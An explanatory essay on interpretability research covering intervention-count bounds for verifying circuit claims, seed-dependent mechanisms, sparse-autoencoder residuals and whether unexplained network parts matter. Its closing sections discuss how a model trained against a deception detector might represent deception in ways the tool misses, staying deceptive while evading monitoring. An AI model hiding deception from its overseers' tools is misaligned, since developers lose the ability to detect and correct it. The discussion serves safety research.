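Researchers can change one number in a neural network, run the same input again and attribute any difference in the output to that change. Astronomers could not remove Saturn to see how Uranus would move without it. Checks are therefore far easier in neural networks than in the other cases, although a reliable check still takes some planning.

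He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, calculated how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. If α is the accepted chance of asserting a false claim, then

average number of interventions ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ D

D measures how much information each intervention gives for distinguishing the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, at least about 300 interventions are needed. If the claim depends on which of two candidates scores higher, D shrinks with the square of the difference between their scores, so halving the difference quadruples the number of interventions needed. If D is zero, no number of interventions is enough.

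The team tested 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion weights and established 220 of them. A typical claim was that a certain number of attention heads is enough to carry the answer to a task. The team had predicted what resources each check would need, and about nine in ten checks fell within the expected range. Less careful methods were unreliable. For example, checking only whether the measured score on 100 prompts passed a threshold led to accepting false claims 38% of the time when the true score was close to the threshold.

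Such a claim applies to one network. He and colleagues also examined ten training runs of the same language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run, a single attention head carried the answer to a task, with 99% accuracy. In another, five heads carried it, with 97% accuracy. One network can also contain several mechanisms for the same task. Méloux and colleagues cite the "hydra effect", in which removing an apparently important component changes nothing because other components can take over its function. An intervention that changes nothing is therefore weaker evidence against a proposed cause than it first appears.

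The size of the residual also depends on how many of an SAE's features the researcher allows to be active at once. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports results for SAEs with 8,192 features, trained on data from a captioned-image collection. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 reduced the residual from 0.280 to 0.215, although the network itself was unchanged. An unexplained share of 28% or 22% therefore means little without the setting that produced it. Plotting the error against the number of active features would show how quickly it falls, and patterns that persist at every setting are less likely to come from one arbitrary choice.

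### Whether the leftovers are harmless

Training can shape every part of a neural network, including the parts an explanation leaves out. Those parts may therefore serve a purpose, unlike the heat that pushed the Pioneer spacecraft, which played no part in steering them. The essay *Lurking in the Noise* argues that it is dangerous to treat what an explanation leaves out as harmless.

Its example is an imaginary biologist who wants to sterilise a dangerous bacterium. The biologist's model explains 90% of the variation in how much protein each piece of RNA produces, and the other 10% looks like noise. None of the bacterium's proteins respond to heat, so the biologist heats everything to 40 °C. The bacterium survives because one piece of RNA is folded into a knot that opens above 40 °C, which starts the production of protective proteins. RNA folding also caused the 10% of variation that the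 model left unexplained.

The essay applies the same reasoning to superposition. If a network packs eight features into three dimensions as the corners of a certain symmetrical shape, it can assign the features to the corners in 2,520 ways. The assignment determines which features interfere with one another, and training should favour one whose interference is useful. An SAE that separates the features cleanly would discard that interference as noise.

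Prieto and colleagues' results partly support this, since their small networks arranged related words so that the overlap helped. But training does not make all interference useful. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) found that interference between features helps predict which combinations of concepts a language model will get wrong. The J-space in Claude is evidence that a component with less than 10% of the variance can matter a great deal.

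Some of the residual may come from the SAE, not the network. The original network never receives the SAE's reconstruction, so it cannot have learned to use the errors that the SAE introduces. The essay's argument applies only to missing features and dense structure.

The essay also says that every part of a sufficiently smart model is "optimized to kill you". A reader objected that even dangerous bacteria are not optimised to kill people, because they need hosts to spread, and a reply agreed. Developers likewise train language models to predict text and earn rewards, not to cause harm. Leftover parts may well be useful to a model without being dangerous. They become a threat if the model has learned to pursue something harmful, which is a separate question.

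The essay claims that developers should never train a model against their interpretability tools. Suppose they penalise a model whenever a tool detects a feature for deception. The model can avoid the penalty by deceiving less or by representing deception in a way that the tool misses. The second is always possible because every current tool leaves something out. If training leads to that result, the model will be as deceptive as before, but the tool will no longer detect the deception.

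This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that training will always hide the problem. The result depends on which change is easier to learn. If many later layers rely on the deception feature, moving it would require changing all of them, so learning to deceive less might be easier. A weak penalty also pushes the model less strongly than a strong one toward changes the tool can't detect.

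Developers could use a second tool, one that was not used in training, to check which change had occurred. It should work differently from the first, because two SAEs trained on the same activations may miss the same things. Lattice QCD was similarly independent of the collider data. The essay accepts using an imperfect tool to check a finished model. But if developers retrain the model until it passes, they are selecting for models whose problems the second tool cannot detect, and its results become less trustworthy too.
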